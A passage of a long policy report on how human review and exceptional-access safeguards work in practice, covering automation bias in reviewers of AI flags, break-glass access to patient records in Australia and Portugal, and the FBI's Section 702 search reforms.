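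One experiment gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced dropped from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Wrong advice made most of these specialists worse at their normal kind of work. The experiment measures how much a reviewer helps when software is wrong, but because the errors were planted, it can't show how often real software makes them.

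Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. In another experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose the right treatment less often when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation. Other research in the paper found that explanations can reduce excessive reliance on software, particularly when the task is hard and people have an incentive to get it right. An explanation probably helps most when it makes checking easier. For example, Jonas can read the sentence in which Marta names the night if the software points him to it, but he can't check a statement that her "overall pattern is consistent with planned violence".

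Reviewers may also have the wrong priorities. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer at Marta's company might likewise think first of what a missed attack would do to his employer.

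Outside the laboratory, the usual evidence is how often reviewers agree with the software. Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to question how independently the officers judge. But an agreement rate is informative only if somebody also establishes who was right when the reviewers and the software disagreed. If the software were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, officers who caught every error and made none of their own would agree with it 95 per cent of the time. Officers who missed every error and rejected some correct recommendations at random could have the same agreement rate.

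Time pressure makes careful checking harder. EDPS cites research from aviation suggesting that people look even less for contradictory evidence when they have to decide quickly. Workload and management can have a similar effect over months. In Poland, employment advisers could change the category an algorithm assigned to each job seeker, but they had too many clients and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits, but targets rewarded them for the number they issued. Neither case shows how much lack of time contributed to the failure, because several things went wrong at once.

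### Which decision needs a reason

The EDPS mentions that organisations may ask reviewers to explain why they rejected the software's output. This seems reasonable, because the explanations could help engineers improve the software. But the requirement also makes agreeing with the software easier than disagreeing. If a reviewer can approve a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to dismiss it, they will probably approve more flags late in the afternoon.

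The trials on prescribing support this concern, although they did not test reviewers of automated decisions. Doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics when they had to give an explanation. The trial of the nearly hard stop is even closer to Jonas's situation, because the doctors were disagreeing with software. When disagreement required a phone call, they went along with the software about four times as often, including in some cases where the patient needed the drug. Both trials suggest that adding a requirement to one option pushes people towards the other, whether or not the other is right.

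The company should therefore require a fuller explanation for overriding a user's choice than for respecting it. Jonas would write a paragraph to refer Marta to the police and a line to dismiss the flag. Auditors still need that line so that they can also look for missed emergencies. Where a missed emergency is much worse than a needless override, as when the override locks a phone for two hours, the company might reasonably require equal effort for both decisions.

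Fear of blame also affects the choice. EDPS notes that reviewers may hesitate to reject a recommendation in case it later proves correct. If Jonas dismisses the flag and the landlord's house burns down, his name is on the decision. If he approves it and Marta turns out to be a novelist, he can point to the software's score of 0.93. The company could counter this by promising not to punish him for a dismissal that was reasonable given what he knew.

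### Whether human review can be made to work

Some scholars doubt that better forms and working conditions are enough. Ben Green, whose 2022 critique EDPS cites, argued that people generally can't do what oversight policies expect of them, and that such policies make flawed software look acceptable and shift responsibility from the institutions that adopt it to the staff who operate it. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people could oversee it, before putting it into service.

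Sterz and colleagues are more optimistic, and EDPS largely adopts their view that review can work if the reviewer has the means to intervene, the relevant information, real authority to disagree and the right intentions. Laux, whom EDPS also discusses, accepts that reviewers are fallible and sometimes biased. He would design the institution to account for this, with collective decisions, limited terms for reviewers, published tests of their performance and a route to the courts.

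The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Green would keep the software out of use until somebody shows that the review works, whereas a company that follows the four conditions might start using it as soon as they seem to be in place. Requiring proof first, as Green does, is safer for police referrals. The company can test its reviewers on old or invented conversations before it sends any user's name to the police.

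An independent reviewer with enough time is a sensible safeguard, but the direct evidence for it is weaker than for a visible reason or a prompt personal warning. Meeker and colleagues measured the effect of a visible reason in a randomised trial. Jiang and colleagues measured a very large effect from a prompt personal warning, though the doubts described above apply to that result. The evidence for independent review comes mainly from studies of how reviewers fail without time, authority or a view of their own.

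The EDPS recommends having a second person check critical decisions, either after the first or at the same time without knowing the first person's answer. The choice between these can make a large difference. Suppose that each of two reviewers wrongly approves 30 per cent of false alarms, and the company acts only if both approve. If their mistakes are independent, 9 per cent of false alarms get through. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, the figure remains 30 per cent, even though the log shows two signatures. In practice the figure would probably fall in between, because both reviewers would find the same messages alarming. Requiring two approvals also means that fewer real emergencies are approved. If each reviewer independently approves 90 per cent of them, both approve only 81 per cent.

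The software can bias the first reviewer in the same way. EDPS suggests that reviewers make their own judgement before they see the system's, as some radiologists do. Jonas could read Marta's conversation and record his view before the screen showed the score. But he would still know that the software had flagged everything in his queue. Adding unflagged conversations to his queue would remove that clue, but it would also expose the private messages of people whom nobody suspects.

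Invented cases avoid that problem. Airport security uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they noticed. The EDPS recommends it as a way to keep reviewers attentive when real errors are rare. For police referrals, the company would insert harmless conversations that the software wrongly flags, along with some realistic threats, and stop any referral of these invented cases before it reached the police.

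Harmless test cases would also measure how often a reviewer wrongly approves a false alarm, which an agreement rate can't. If Jonas approved 6 of 20 such cases, his error rate would be 30 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. In the earlier example, a company had 1,000 false alarms a month and its reviewer was assumed to approve 5 per cent of them, producing 50 needless reports alongside 81 justified ones. At 30 per cent there would be 300 needless reports, and the share of justified ones would drop from 62 to 21 per cent.

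## Records of emergency access to patient files

Each experiment on written reasons and warnings tested a few safeguards for a limited time. Hospitals and health agencies have run break-glass access for years, and their logs better show how often people use an exceptional power once it is part of the working day. In every working system described below, a member of staff decides to open the file, and the software carries out and logs that decision.

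### Why hospitals don't simply refuse

Hospital software usually uses job and department to decide who may open a patient's file. This can delay urgent care, for example when a patient on the heart ward has a seizure and the neurologist on call is not listed as treating him. If the software denies her access, she has to find an administrator during the seizure. If it allows and logs the access, the worst likely result is that someone reads a file without good reason, and the hospital can identify them. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, explains that clinical work is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and that in a crisis access to information comes before privacy.

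Refusing access may also protect privacy less than it seems to. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues note in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (2013) that health staff frequently work around access rules to get their daily work done. If the neurologist borrows a colleague's password, the file is opened anyway and the log contains the wrong name.

A hospital has to give many people emergency access to patient files, since nobody knows who will be on duty when an emergency happens. Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018), in *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, point out that everyone trained to respond to emergencies can then open confidential files without a medical reason.

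### Locked records in Australia

My Health Record is Australia's national online summary of a person's health, including diagnoses, medicines, allergies and test results. Since early 2019, people have had a record unless they opted out, and about nine in ten have one. By default, any registered organisation involved in a patient's care can open their record.

Suppose Helen has a psychiatric diagnosis that she doesn't want her local pharmacy to see. She can put a code on her whole record or on particular documents, and an organisation then needs the code to open them. In June 2019, only 27,215 records, about 0.1 per cent of the total, had a code, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). Codes also protected 3,862 individual documents.

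The emergency access function lets a clinician bypass both kinds of code. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy, sets out the legal conditions in its January 2024 guidance. A clinician may use the function if she reasonably believes that she needs the information to lessen or prevent a serious threat to somebody's life, health or safety, and that getting the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. If the threat is to public health or safety, she doesn't have to seek consent.

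The clearest case for emergency access is a crash victim who arrives unconscious. The guidance also allows it for a man who becomes agitated and incoherent in a pharmacy and threatens the people there, because he can't communicate clearly enough to consent. If a dangerous infection is spreading through a hospital, staff may open the records of recent arrivals to trace its source. As the rule is worded, they could open Helen's records even if she were awake and refused.

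Clinicians normally can't use the emergency access function just because asking for consent would be inconvenient, and working in an emergency department does not entitle them to use it. A patient's forgotten code does not justify using it either, because the patient can reset the code online or by phone. Staff also may not use the function just to check whether a patient has locked anything.

When a clinician selects emergency access, the software prompts her to confirm that the conditions are met. The OAIC recommends consulting a colleague where possible, but she doesn't need anyone's approval. Her whole organisation then has access for five days, even if the emergency lasts only forty minutes, before Helen's settings apply again. In Muslim and Grégoire's hospital design, the software would instead issue a signed token that fixes which categories of record are open and for how long.

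Helen can refuse more strongly only by hiding the diagnosis completely, because emergency access does not open documents she has hidden or deleted, or her personal notes. But then a doctor treating her for an overdose couldn't see it either.

The system automatically notifies its operator, the Australian Digital Health Agency (ADHA), which may ask the organisation to explain each use. The access also appears in a history that Helen can read, and she can choose to receive an email or text message when it happens. Otherwise, she will learn of the access only if she checks the history or somebody tells her. The organisation should keep its own register of emergency accesses, with the reason for each. It must report suspected misuse to ADHA and, where relevant, to the OAIC, even if somebody just pressed the wrong button. Helen therefore has most of the safeguards in Marta's case, but not prior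 approval.

### What the 2019 audit found

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) audited the My Health Record system in 2019 and judged that the Australian Digital Health Agency (ADHA) had largely managed its privacy risks well. ANAO was more critical of emergency access, which ADHA itself had rated a "very high" inherent privacy risk.

Staff used the emergency access function 80 times in July 2018 and 205 times in March 2019. Between those months the country switched from an opt-in to an opt-out system, so there were many more records to open, and the increase is poor evidence that staff had become more careless. Even the higher figure was only about 0.1 per cent of all accesses to the system.

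Most uses of the emergency function overrode no patient's setting, because only 8.2 per cent involved a record with access controls. If that share held in March 2019, about 17 of the month's 205 uses bypassed a control that a patient had set. In the other 188, the clinician could have opened the record normally, provided she was treating the patient.

ANAO describes the 8.2 per cent as the cases in which staff used the function as intended. It is tempting to conclude that 8.2 per cent of uses were lawful and the rest were not, but this confuses two questions. One is whether the patient had locked anything, and the other is whether there was an emergency that met the legal conditions:

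| | Conditions met | Conditions not met |
|---|---|---|
| Record locked | Justified override of the patient's choice | Casual overuse that overrides the patient's choice |
| Record not locked | Real emergency, but no setting to override | Casual overuse that overrides no setting |

The 8.2 per cent is the total for the top row and doesn't show how those cases divide between the two columns. If Helen's former husband works at a clinic and opens her locked record out of spite, his access is counted in the 8.2 per cent. A doctor who uses emergency access for an unconscious man, in case he has locked some of his documents, is counted in the other 91.8 per cent if he has locked none. She has probably done nothing wrong, because the guidance warns that emergency access may reveal nothing extra.

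The figure suggests that locks influenced what staff did. Only about one record in a thousand had a code, yet about one emergency use in twelve involved a record with controls. If staff had pressed the button at random, there would have been far fewer such cases. Presumably some staff encountered a lock and decided to bypass it, for good or bad reasons.

Needless use of emergency access on unlocked records does patients little direct harm, but it makes reviewing harder, because a reviewer checking whether anyone wrongly overrode a patient's choice has to find the 17 relevant entries among 205. Since ANAO could report how many records had controls, the operator evidently had the information to put those entries first. ANAO itself suggested more training for healthcare providers.

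ADHA asked for a written explanation of every emergency use and kept detailed records of the answers, which is more than many hospitals do with their logs. However, its written procedure didn't cover what to do next. Some organisations never replied, so ADHA could not establish whether they had interfered with anyone's privacy. Others sent replies that indicated a possible breach of the law. At the time of the audit, neither ADHA nor the organisations involved had passed any of these cases to the Information Commissioner.

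Here the log recorded the access and somebody read it, but escalation failed. Anyone judging by the number of breaches reported to the Commissioner would have concluded that emergency access was almost never misused. The Commissioner's office was not finding the cases itself either. ADHA had funded it to carry out at least four privacy assessments between October 2017 and June 2019, but it completed none in that period. ADHA and the health department agreed to review how they monitored emergency access and reported possible breaches.

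### What clinics told the regulator

Five years later, OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024) compared the operator's log with what the users said about themselves. The log contained 6,557 emergency uses for 2022, or about 546 a month, more than two and a half times the figure for March 2019. The regulator chose 150 general practices and 150 retail pharmacies that, according to the log, had each used the function at least once that year. Of these 300 organisations, 272 answered at least part of a questionnaire.

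Of the 222 organisations that answered a question about how often they had used emergency access in 2022, 145 (65 per cent) said they hadn't used it at all. Only 37 answered accurately, although the questionnaire offered ranges such as "3-10", so nobody had to remember an exact number.

Of the organisations that responded, 89 had a policy on what records to keep after emergency access, but almost half of those kept no such records. Only 28 per cent of all respondents said they recorded each use, and all but one of their registers appeared to be incomplete when the OAIC compared them with the operator's log. Most relied on staff to make the entries by hand. The operator's log was more complete because the software created entries automatically.

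Fewer than 13 per cent of respondents reviewed the access logs. Almost none had ever identified any misuse, but this finding is weaker because most of them didn't check the logs, where misuse would have appeared.

Sixteen organisations had identified actual or possible misuse. Six of them said they had notified ADHA, and five said they had notified the OAIC, which could confirm only three of those notifications. Among the organisations that had never found misuse, 66 per cent said they would notify ADHA if they did. The group of sixteen is small, but the contrast is another reason to distrust what organisations say they would do.

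The survey prompted some organisations to review their own use, and they found possible cases of inappropriate access that had not been resolved despite years of automatic notices. In May 2024, the OAIC was working with some of these organisations and considering regulatory action over other cases.

These results don't describe emergency departments. General practices and pharmacies accounted for 37 per cent of uses (2,443 of 6,557). (OAIC gives the share as 24 per cent, but that matches the pharmacies alone.) The regulator had no power to assess public hospitals in this way, and they probably see many more patients who are unconscious or in immediate danger. The regulator also deliberately included some organisations that used the function heavily, so the sample doesn't exactly represent all practices and pharmacies.

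### Five per cent or 63 per cent

Two figures in the assessment seem to contradict each other on whether misuse of emergency access was rare or normal. Only 5 per cent of respondents gave exclusively unauthorised reasons for access, but over 63 per cent selected no reason that matched the emergency provision in the law.

Both can be true, because many respondents fall into neither of the obvious groups. The approximate numbers are:

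| Answer about reasons | Organisations |
|---|---|
| At least one emergency reason | 100 |
| No emergency reason, but at least one that another part of the law may allow | 60 |
| Only unauthorised reasons | 14 |
| Did not know, or said they did not use the function | 98 |

The OAIC gives the last two numbers, and the first two follow from its percentages. The 14 organisations in the third row are the 5 per cent. The last three rows add up to 172 of the 272 organisations, which is the 63 per cent. More than half of those 172 gave no reason.

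Most of the 60 in the second row had probably used the function with the patient's consent, which was the second most common reason overall. If Helen asks the pharmacist at the counter to check her allergies, he can lawfully look at her record, but she should give him the code, or reset it if she has forgotten it. Using emergency access instead is casual overuse, even though it doesn't override her consent.

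The 5 per cent also reflects a lenient count, because OAIC treated staff who looked at their own records as possibly authorised under another part of the law, although it advises them not to use emergency access for this. The clearly unauthorised reasons included training staff, checking employees' health information and seeing whether a patient had restricted any documents.

The results are more informative without the 98 organisations that gave no reason. Of the remaining 174, about 43 per cent gave no emergency reason and 8 per cent gave only unauthorised ones. These figures still count organisations, not accesses. Respondents could tick as many reasons as they liked, so a pharmacy that used the function once in an emergency and fifty times to save effort would be in the first row. The survey therefore can't show what share of the 6,557 uses met the legal conditions.

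### When the exception is the normal route

Staff at some hospitals use exceptions much more often than Australian clinicians do. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions to its access rules. They concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. They also judged that auditing the logs for misuse was infeasible, because the logs were huge and most of the recorded reasons were uninformative or chosen from a standard list.

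According to *My Notes*, an unsigned set of reading notes on the study, staff had written only 8 per cent of the reasons themselves. The notes also distinguish emergency access from a more general exception called actualisation. Few people could use emergency access, and they used it so rarely that there was too little to analyse. A much larger share of the staff could use actualisation, which had become routine. An auditor who counted only emergency accesses would have concluded that staff rarely used exceptions. Emergency access may have stayed rare because staff had an easier alternative.

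Ferreira and colleagues studied what happened when São João Hospital in Porto added a warning and a compulsory reason for access to genetic reports. A Portuguese law allows only a defined group of health professionals to see genetic information, so staff who broke the glass there overrode a legal rule, not a patient's refusal. Until April 2009 the hospital's record system did not enforce the rule, and other staff could open genetic reports freely. From May 2009, anyone outside the group saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to select or type a reason before continuing.

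By the end of 2012, people outside the group had tried to open a report 5,608 times. They went ahead 3,071 times (55 per cent) and gave up 2,537 times (45 per cent). Ferreira and colleagues count the second number as accesses that the warning prevented. However, the monthly averages that follow from their data make this doubtful:

| Monthly average | Before the warning (18 months) | With the warning (44 months) |
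|---|---|---|
| Reports opened by authorised staff | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| Reports opened by other staff | 46.8 | 69.8 |
| Attempts abandoned by other staff | none | 57.7 |
| Share of openings by other staff | 84% | 84% |

Authorised staff never saw the warning, so they provide a rough comparison. They opened 46 per cent more reports a month in the second period, probably in part because the system held far more reports by then. Other staff opened 49 per cent more. If the warning had deterred nearly half of the people who would otherwise have read a report, openings by other staff should have grown much more slowly than openings by authorised staff.

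One possible explanation, which Ferreira and colleagues raise, is that many people closed the window and then tried again. The three people who broke the glass most often also gave up often, one of them about half the time. The comparison is rough, because authorised staff opened just 159 reports before the change and the list of authorised people may have become out of date. But a company that counted abandoned attempts as prevented overrides could easily overestimate how well its safeguard works if people tried again later.

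The reasons staff gave were of limited use. In 40 per cent of cases they selected a preset statement that the matter was urgent, and in 27 per cent they claimed that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorised group. Each of the three heaviest users relied almost entirely on one reason for years. One claimed to belong to the group all 131 times, and another typed 124 times that they had requested the patient's test.

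These people may have been telling the truth. In more than half of the reasons that staff typed themselves, the writer stated that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If that was true, the hospital was making doctors break the glass to read results they had requested, and the sensible remedy was to change the list of authorised people. Rostad and Edsberg likewise thought that the informative reasons in their log could help a hospital meet ordinary needs without exceptions. Fewer unnecessary exceptions would also leave reviewers more time for the doubtful ones.

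The number of typed reasons in Porto fell by almost 60 per cent in 2012 compared with the two previous years. Ferreira and colleagues couldn't tell whether staff had become more careful, had switched to the ready-made reasons or were getting the information elsewhere, such as from paper files. If staff were using other sources, the drop would mean only that the log had become less complete.

In Porto, 84 per cent of the openings were exceptions, compared with about 0.1 per cent of accesses in My Health Record. This share depends at least as much on how strict the ordinary rule is as on how the staff behave. The Porto rule excluded most of the people who wanted the reports, while almost nobody was locked out in Australia because so few patients had set a lock. The higher share in Porto therefore doesn't mean that Portuguese doctors respected privacy less.

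### Picking out the suspicious entries

None of these counts establishes how often staff misused their access. Two later studies tried to find the entries that somebody should investigate.

*Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) describes a method for analysing break-glass access at the Academic Medical Center, a large hospital in Amsterdam. The software divides users into groups and profiles each person's behaviour in simple charts. It measures how far each person differs from others in their group. The researchers discussed the results with experts at the hospital, who could understand the charts and use them to look into suspicious behaviour.

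The method may flag the only specialist in a rare disease, whose legitimate access looks unusual, and it will miss a nurse who opens her neighbours' files if the whole ward does the same. It is therefore better at finding one person who misuses access than at finding a bad habit that everybody shares, and the Norwegian and Australian findings suggest a shared habit.

Stark and colleagues sorted more than 60,000 transactions at a large university hospital into plausible and questionable ones. They checked the results by hand and asked outside experts to evaluate them. The hospital's data protection officer could then focus on the questionable transactions instead of checking random samples.

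Reviewing the transactions that the software flags is probably a better use of the officer's time than checking at random, but she should still do some random checks. Suppose the software flags 1,000 of the 60,000 transactions and she finds that 300 of them were misuse. She still doesn't know how much misuse is among the other 59,000. If she also checks 200 of those at random and finds 2 cases of misuse, there could be hundreds of cases among the 59,000.

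### Why the log and the answers disagree

The simplest explanation for the 145 Australian organisations that denied using emergency access is that the person who filled in the questionnaire didn't know it had been used. A practice manager may have answered for a dozen colleagues, any of whom could have used the function. Depending on the software, it may appear as a button, a checkbox or an item in a drop-down list, so a busy pharmacist might select it without realising what it is. Some of the uses had also happened more than 18 months before the survey closed in August 2023.

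Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit anything to a regulator, since the questionnaire warned that their answers could lead to further regulatory activity. It still seems more likely that most did not know the correct number, because even organisations that said they recorded every use usually had too few entries. Differences in counting could explain a clinic's answer of 8 when the log had 11, but not an answer of zero.

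The log is clearly the better evidence of how often staff used the function. It can also show which organisation opened which record, when, and whether the patient had set a control. But if a pharmacy opened a patient's locked record, the log alone can't show whether the patient had collapsed or an assistant had opened it out of curiosity.

The log of emergency access also misses much of the snooping that patients worry about. Almost no patient files have a code, so a curious employee can usually open one without the emergency function, and the access will look like ordinary care. As far as the American trial reported, the hospital staff who received email warnings did not have to get past a patient's lock either.

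A survey can show why staff used emergency access and whether anyone checks its use, which the operator's log cannot. The Australian answers about policies and reviews are probably more reliable than the answers about numbers, since a manager is more likely to know whether the clinic has a training course than how often a colleague used emergency access. But respondents had an incentive to overstate the quality of their arrangements, and a policy on keeping records was poor evidence that anyone kept them.

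To judge whether an override met its conditions, a reviewer has to combine the two kinds of evidence for the same event. The operator could pick log entries at random, with extra weight on records the patient had locked, and within a few days ask the named user what had happened. It could then compare the answer with the notes the clinic or pharmacy made at the time. ADHA's written queries were already close to this, but it did not pursue the organisations that failed to answer. If the pharmacy replied that Helen had collapsed, but had no note of an ambulance or even of a visit that Thursday, the reviewer would have a specific case to send to the Commissioner.

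## Before-and-after evidence from FBI searches and police stops

The FBI changed its safeguards on searches of Americans' messages every year from 2019 to 2024, and the US government publishes annual counts of those searches. The count fell by 99 per cent between 2020 and 2025. It is hard to tell which changes caused the fall, or whether the FBI gave up only the searches it should not have made. New York's police department changed a single rule about street stops in 2013, so the effect of that change is easier to isolate. In both cases people decide whether to make the search or stop, so neither is direct evidence about software that acts alone.

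### What an FBI search involves

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American phone and internet companies, without a court order for each target. The agencies may not target Americans this way. But suppose Ruth, who lives in Ohio, emails a cousin in Istanbul who is a target. The government collects her emails to him, and the FBI may receive them if he is relevant to an open national security investigation.

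An FBI analyst can search this material for Ruth's name, phone number or email address. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must design the search to avoid retrieving much else. The FBI holds only part of the collection. In 2025 it received material on about 3 per cent of the 349,823 targets, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

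Nobody asks Ruth's permission, and she will probably never learn of the search. In an ordinary criminal case, police would normally need a judge's warrant to read her emails without her consent, but the FBI analyst does not. Her protection depends instead on written reasons, approval within the FBI and later audits. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI employees searched Section 702 material in the year to April 2025, so the FBI, like a hospital, has to supervise many people with exceptional access.

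### The reforms, year by year

Most public information about the reforms comes from *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. From about 2016, lawyers in the department's National Security Division found a growing number of improper searches, many by staff who misunderstood the rules. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the rules each year, held that the FBI's repeated violations made its procedures unlawful. The court also objected that the FBI, unlike the other agencies with access, did not require staff to record why they were searching for an American.

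The FBI introduced written justifications in 2019. Its software hid the content of search results until the analyst gave a reason, but the analyst could choose a ready-made one from a menu. In August 2020 the attorney general authorised a new internal audit office to check compliance, and the FBI set it up that October.

Serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. One analyst used a tool for entering many search terms at once to search for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. FBI staff also searched without sufficient grounds for members of Congress, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and people suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol. In September 2021, the court described the problems as "substantial and persistent".

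The written justification had several weaknesses. Analysts chose a reason from a menu, which took little thought, and they did so only after running the search. One reason could cover a batch of thousands of people. The software also included Section 702 material in general searches unless the user excluded it, so some staff didn't know they were searching it. The FBI had chosen this setting so that nobody would overlook a threat. The early failure is therefore poor evidence against written reasons in general. In the antibiotic trial, doctors had to give their reasons before completing the order, and colleagues could read those reasons.

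In the summer of 2021 the FBI reversed the default, so that staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 material. It also began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches. That autumn it replaced the menu with a box where staff had to type the facts. From March 2022, searches for politicians, political organisations and journalists needed the deputy director's approval, while searches for religious figures needed a lawyer's.

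In June 2023 the FBI added escalating sanctions. An employee who negligently breaks the rules loses access until they retrain. After a second such breach within two years, a lawyer must also approve all their searches for at least two weeks. After a third, a senior official decides whether they can keep their access at all. Deliberate or reckless misuse goes to the FBI's disciplinary investigators. In September 2023 the FBI began to require the written reason before the search, because some staff had found ways to read the results without entering one. It also extended the requirement for a lawyer's approval to every batch of searches.

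Congress wrote many of these measures into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA). The act also requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, unless the search could help avert a threat of death or serious injury. So far the FBI has let only lawyers give this approval. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days. RISAA bans searches made solely to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must preserve or disclose in legal proceedings.

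### The fall in reported searches

The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November:

| Year ending in November | Different search terms used | Earlier count, including repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | about 3.4 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 | about 200,000 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | |
| 2024 | 5,518 | |
| 2025 | 7,413 | |

The government changed how it counts searches when it published the figures for 2022. Under the earlier method, six searches for the same email address counted as six. They now count as one, even if different analysts made them. Comparing the old figure for 2021 with the new one for 2022 exaggerates the fall, but only slightly, because the fall is about 96 per cent when both years are counted the new way.

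Neither column counts people. A search for Ruth's name, her phone number and her two email addresses counts as four terms. The legal category "U.S. person" also includes companies. If a batch of 50 terms includes one that relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as searches for Americans. A change in the use of batches can therefore raise or lower the total a lot without a similar change in the number of Americans affected.

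According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), one user's large batches accounted for almost all of the searches in the first half of 2021. These batches concerned possible American victims of a Russian cyber operation against critical infrastructure. The board is an independent federal agency, but its staff wrote this assessment, and a board with a quorum never voted on it.

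Starting from 2021 is therefore misleading. Measured from 2020, the number of search terms fell by 86 per cent in two years, by half in the next year and by 90 per cent in the year after that. RISAA cannot explain all of the last drop, because it took effect almost five months into that reporting year.

Searches for material that prosecutors must disclose to defendants explain at least part of the small rise in 2025. ODNI reports that the FBI made 1,081 searches for Americans for this purpose in 2025, up from 113 in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, these searches account for about half of the increase. Some of them may have helped the people they concerned.

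### Which reforms deserve the credit

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General examined the year after RISAA, from 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025. It interviewed 26 people and studied internal documents, but relied on the National Security Division to judge whether each search was lawful. The division had checked about 9,089 searches for Americans, possibly including repeats, and found that 127 broke the rules.

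Of those, 68 failed the legal standard for a search. Typing errors caused 37 of the failures, and in 13 cases the analyst forgot to limit the search, for example to certain files. In the remaining 18, the analyst did not have enough facts to justify the search. The other violations were mostly missing approvals, many of them in the first two months of the new rule. A typing error can do harm, since it may bring up a stranger's emails, but these violations are very different from a batch search for 19,000 political donors.

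The share of checked searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and was below 1 per cent in the year after RISAA. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board warns against reading too much into such comparisons, because the lawyers used to visit only 20 to 30 field offices a year and checked short periods at each. A single person could also distort the result. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the overall rate of violations was 5.29 per cent, but would have been 1.61 per cent without one analyst who had misunderstood the rules.

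A rough calculation suggests that the fall in the number of searches did more to reduce failures than the improvement in their quality. If 3.1 per cent of the 119,383 search terms in 2022 had failed the standard, there would have been about 3,700 failures. Lowering only the failure rate, to its level in the year after RISAA, would have left about 900. Reducing only the number of searches, to 9,089, would have left about 280.

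The Inspector General's staff judged which reforms had helped, but they did not try to measure the effect of each one, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. The evidence is better for some reforms than for others.

They credit the opt-in default with a major effect. It ended most accidental searches, and the number of searches dropped immediately after the FBI introduced it. The surveillance court overstated the case in 2022 when it called the new default the only apparent explanation for the drop. The Russian cyber investigation had inflated the earlier figure, and the approval rule for large batches began in the same summer. But it is clear why the default helped. People who don't know that they are searching sensitive material can't judge whether the search is justified, and a better default solves this problem without relying on anyone's judgement.

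The case for requiring approval of batches is also good. From 2019 to 2021, reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches that came from batches. After the FBI required a lawyer's approval for every batch in September 2023, they found two. However, that month the FBI also stopped staff from searching Section 702 material through a large database that had offered the batch tool. Staff ran 11 batches between June and August 2023, one in the next three months and none in the three after that. This restriction may have contributed to the fall, although staff later ran a few batches again, with almost no violations.

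Approval by the deputy director probably improved the most sensitive searches. Reviewers found no such searches after RISAA that failed the legal standard, although nine lacked the necessary approval. Paul Abbate, the deputy director for most of that period, said he read each request in detail and refused several. Other witnesses said he sometimes sent requests back to be narrowed, and one remembered two or three refusals. The FBI doesn't record refused requests, so nobody can check whether it treats similar requests alike. It told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that tracking them would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The office disagreed and suggested a simple spreadsheet. The spreadsheet would be worth having because without it an auditor can't distinguish a careful approver from one who approves everything.

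The main evidence for requiring approval of every search is that 99.3 per cent of searches met the legal standard in the year after RISAA, but there is no comparable year with all the other reforms and without this one. The office also thinks that written reasons probably helped by making staff consider the rules before they searched, and that they made audits easier. The drop in failures after 2021 fits this view, but the free-text box was introduced within months of the new default and the first approval rule. The office thinks training and sanctions probably helped too, but it could not tell whether requiring field office managers to hold regular compliance meetings had any effect.

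The FBI's audit office found that 82 per cent of a sample of searches from April 2020 to March 2021 met the standard, compared with 96 per cent of a sample from July 2021 to March 2022. Lawyers in the National Security Division said that the auditors understood the standard better by the second audit, so some of the increase may have come from changes in how they judged the searches.

One year is a short time for a system with this history, and the Inspector General's staff declined to conclude that the problems were over. The antibiotic trial is a reason for caution because much of the benefit disappeared within a year after the prompt was removed. The FBI's audit office is also fragile. Its national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts. In 2025 the FBI removed the office's senior leadership post and moved the office into another division.

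### Searches that the system did not record

The audits covered every search the FBI had logged and labelled as a search for an American. In August 2024 the National Security Division learned of a function that did not create such log entries. A user could select a target's phone number or email address, open a list of the people who had been in contact with it, and click on a person to read their messages. In Ruth's case, an analyst looking at her cousin's account could have picked her name from the list. That has much the same effect as searching for her, but the software treated it as filtering.

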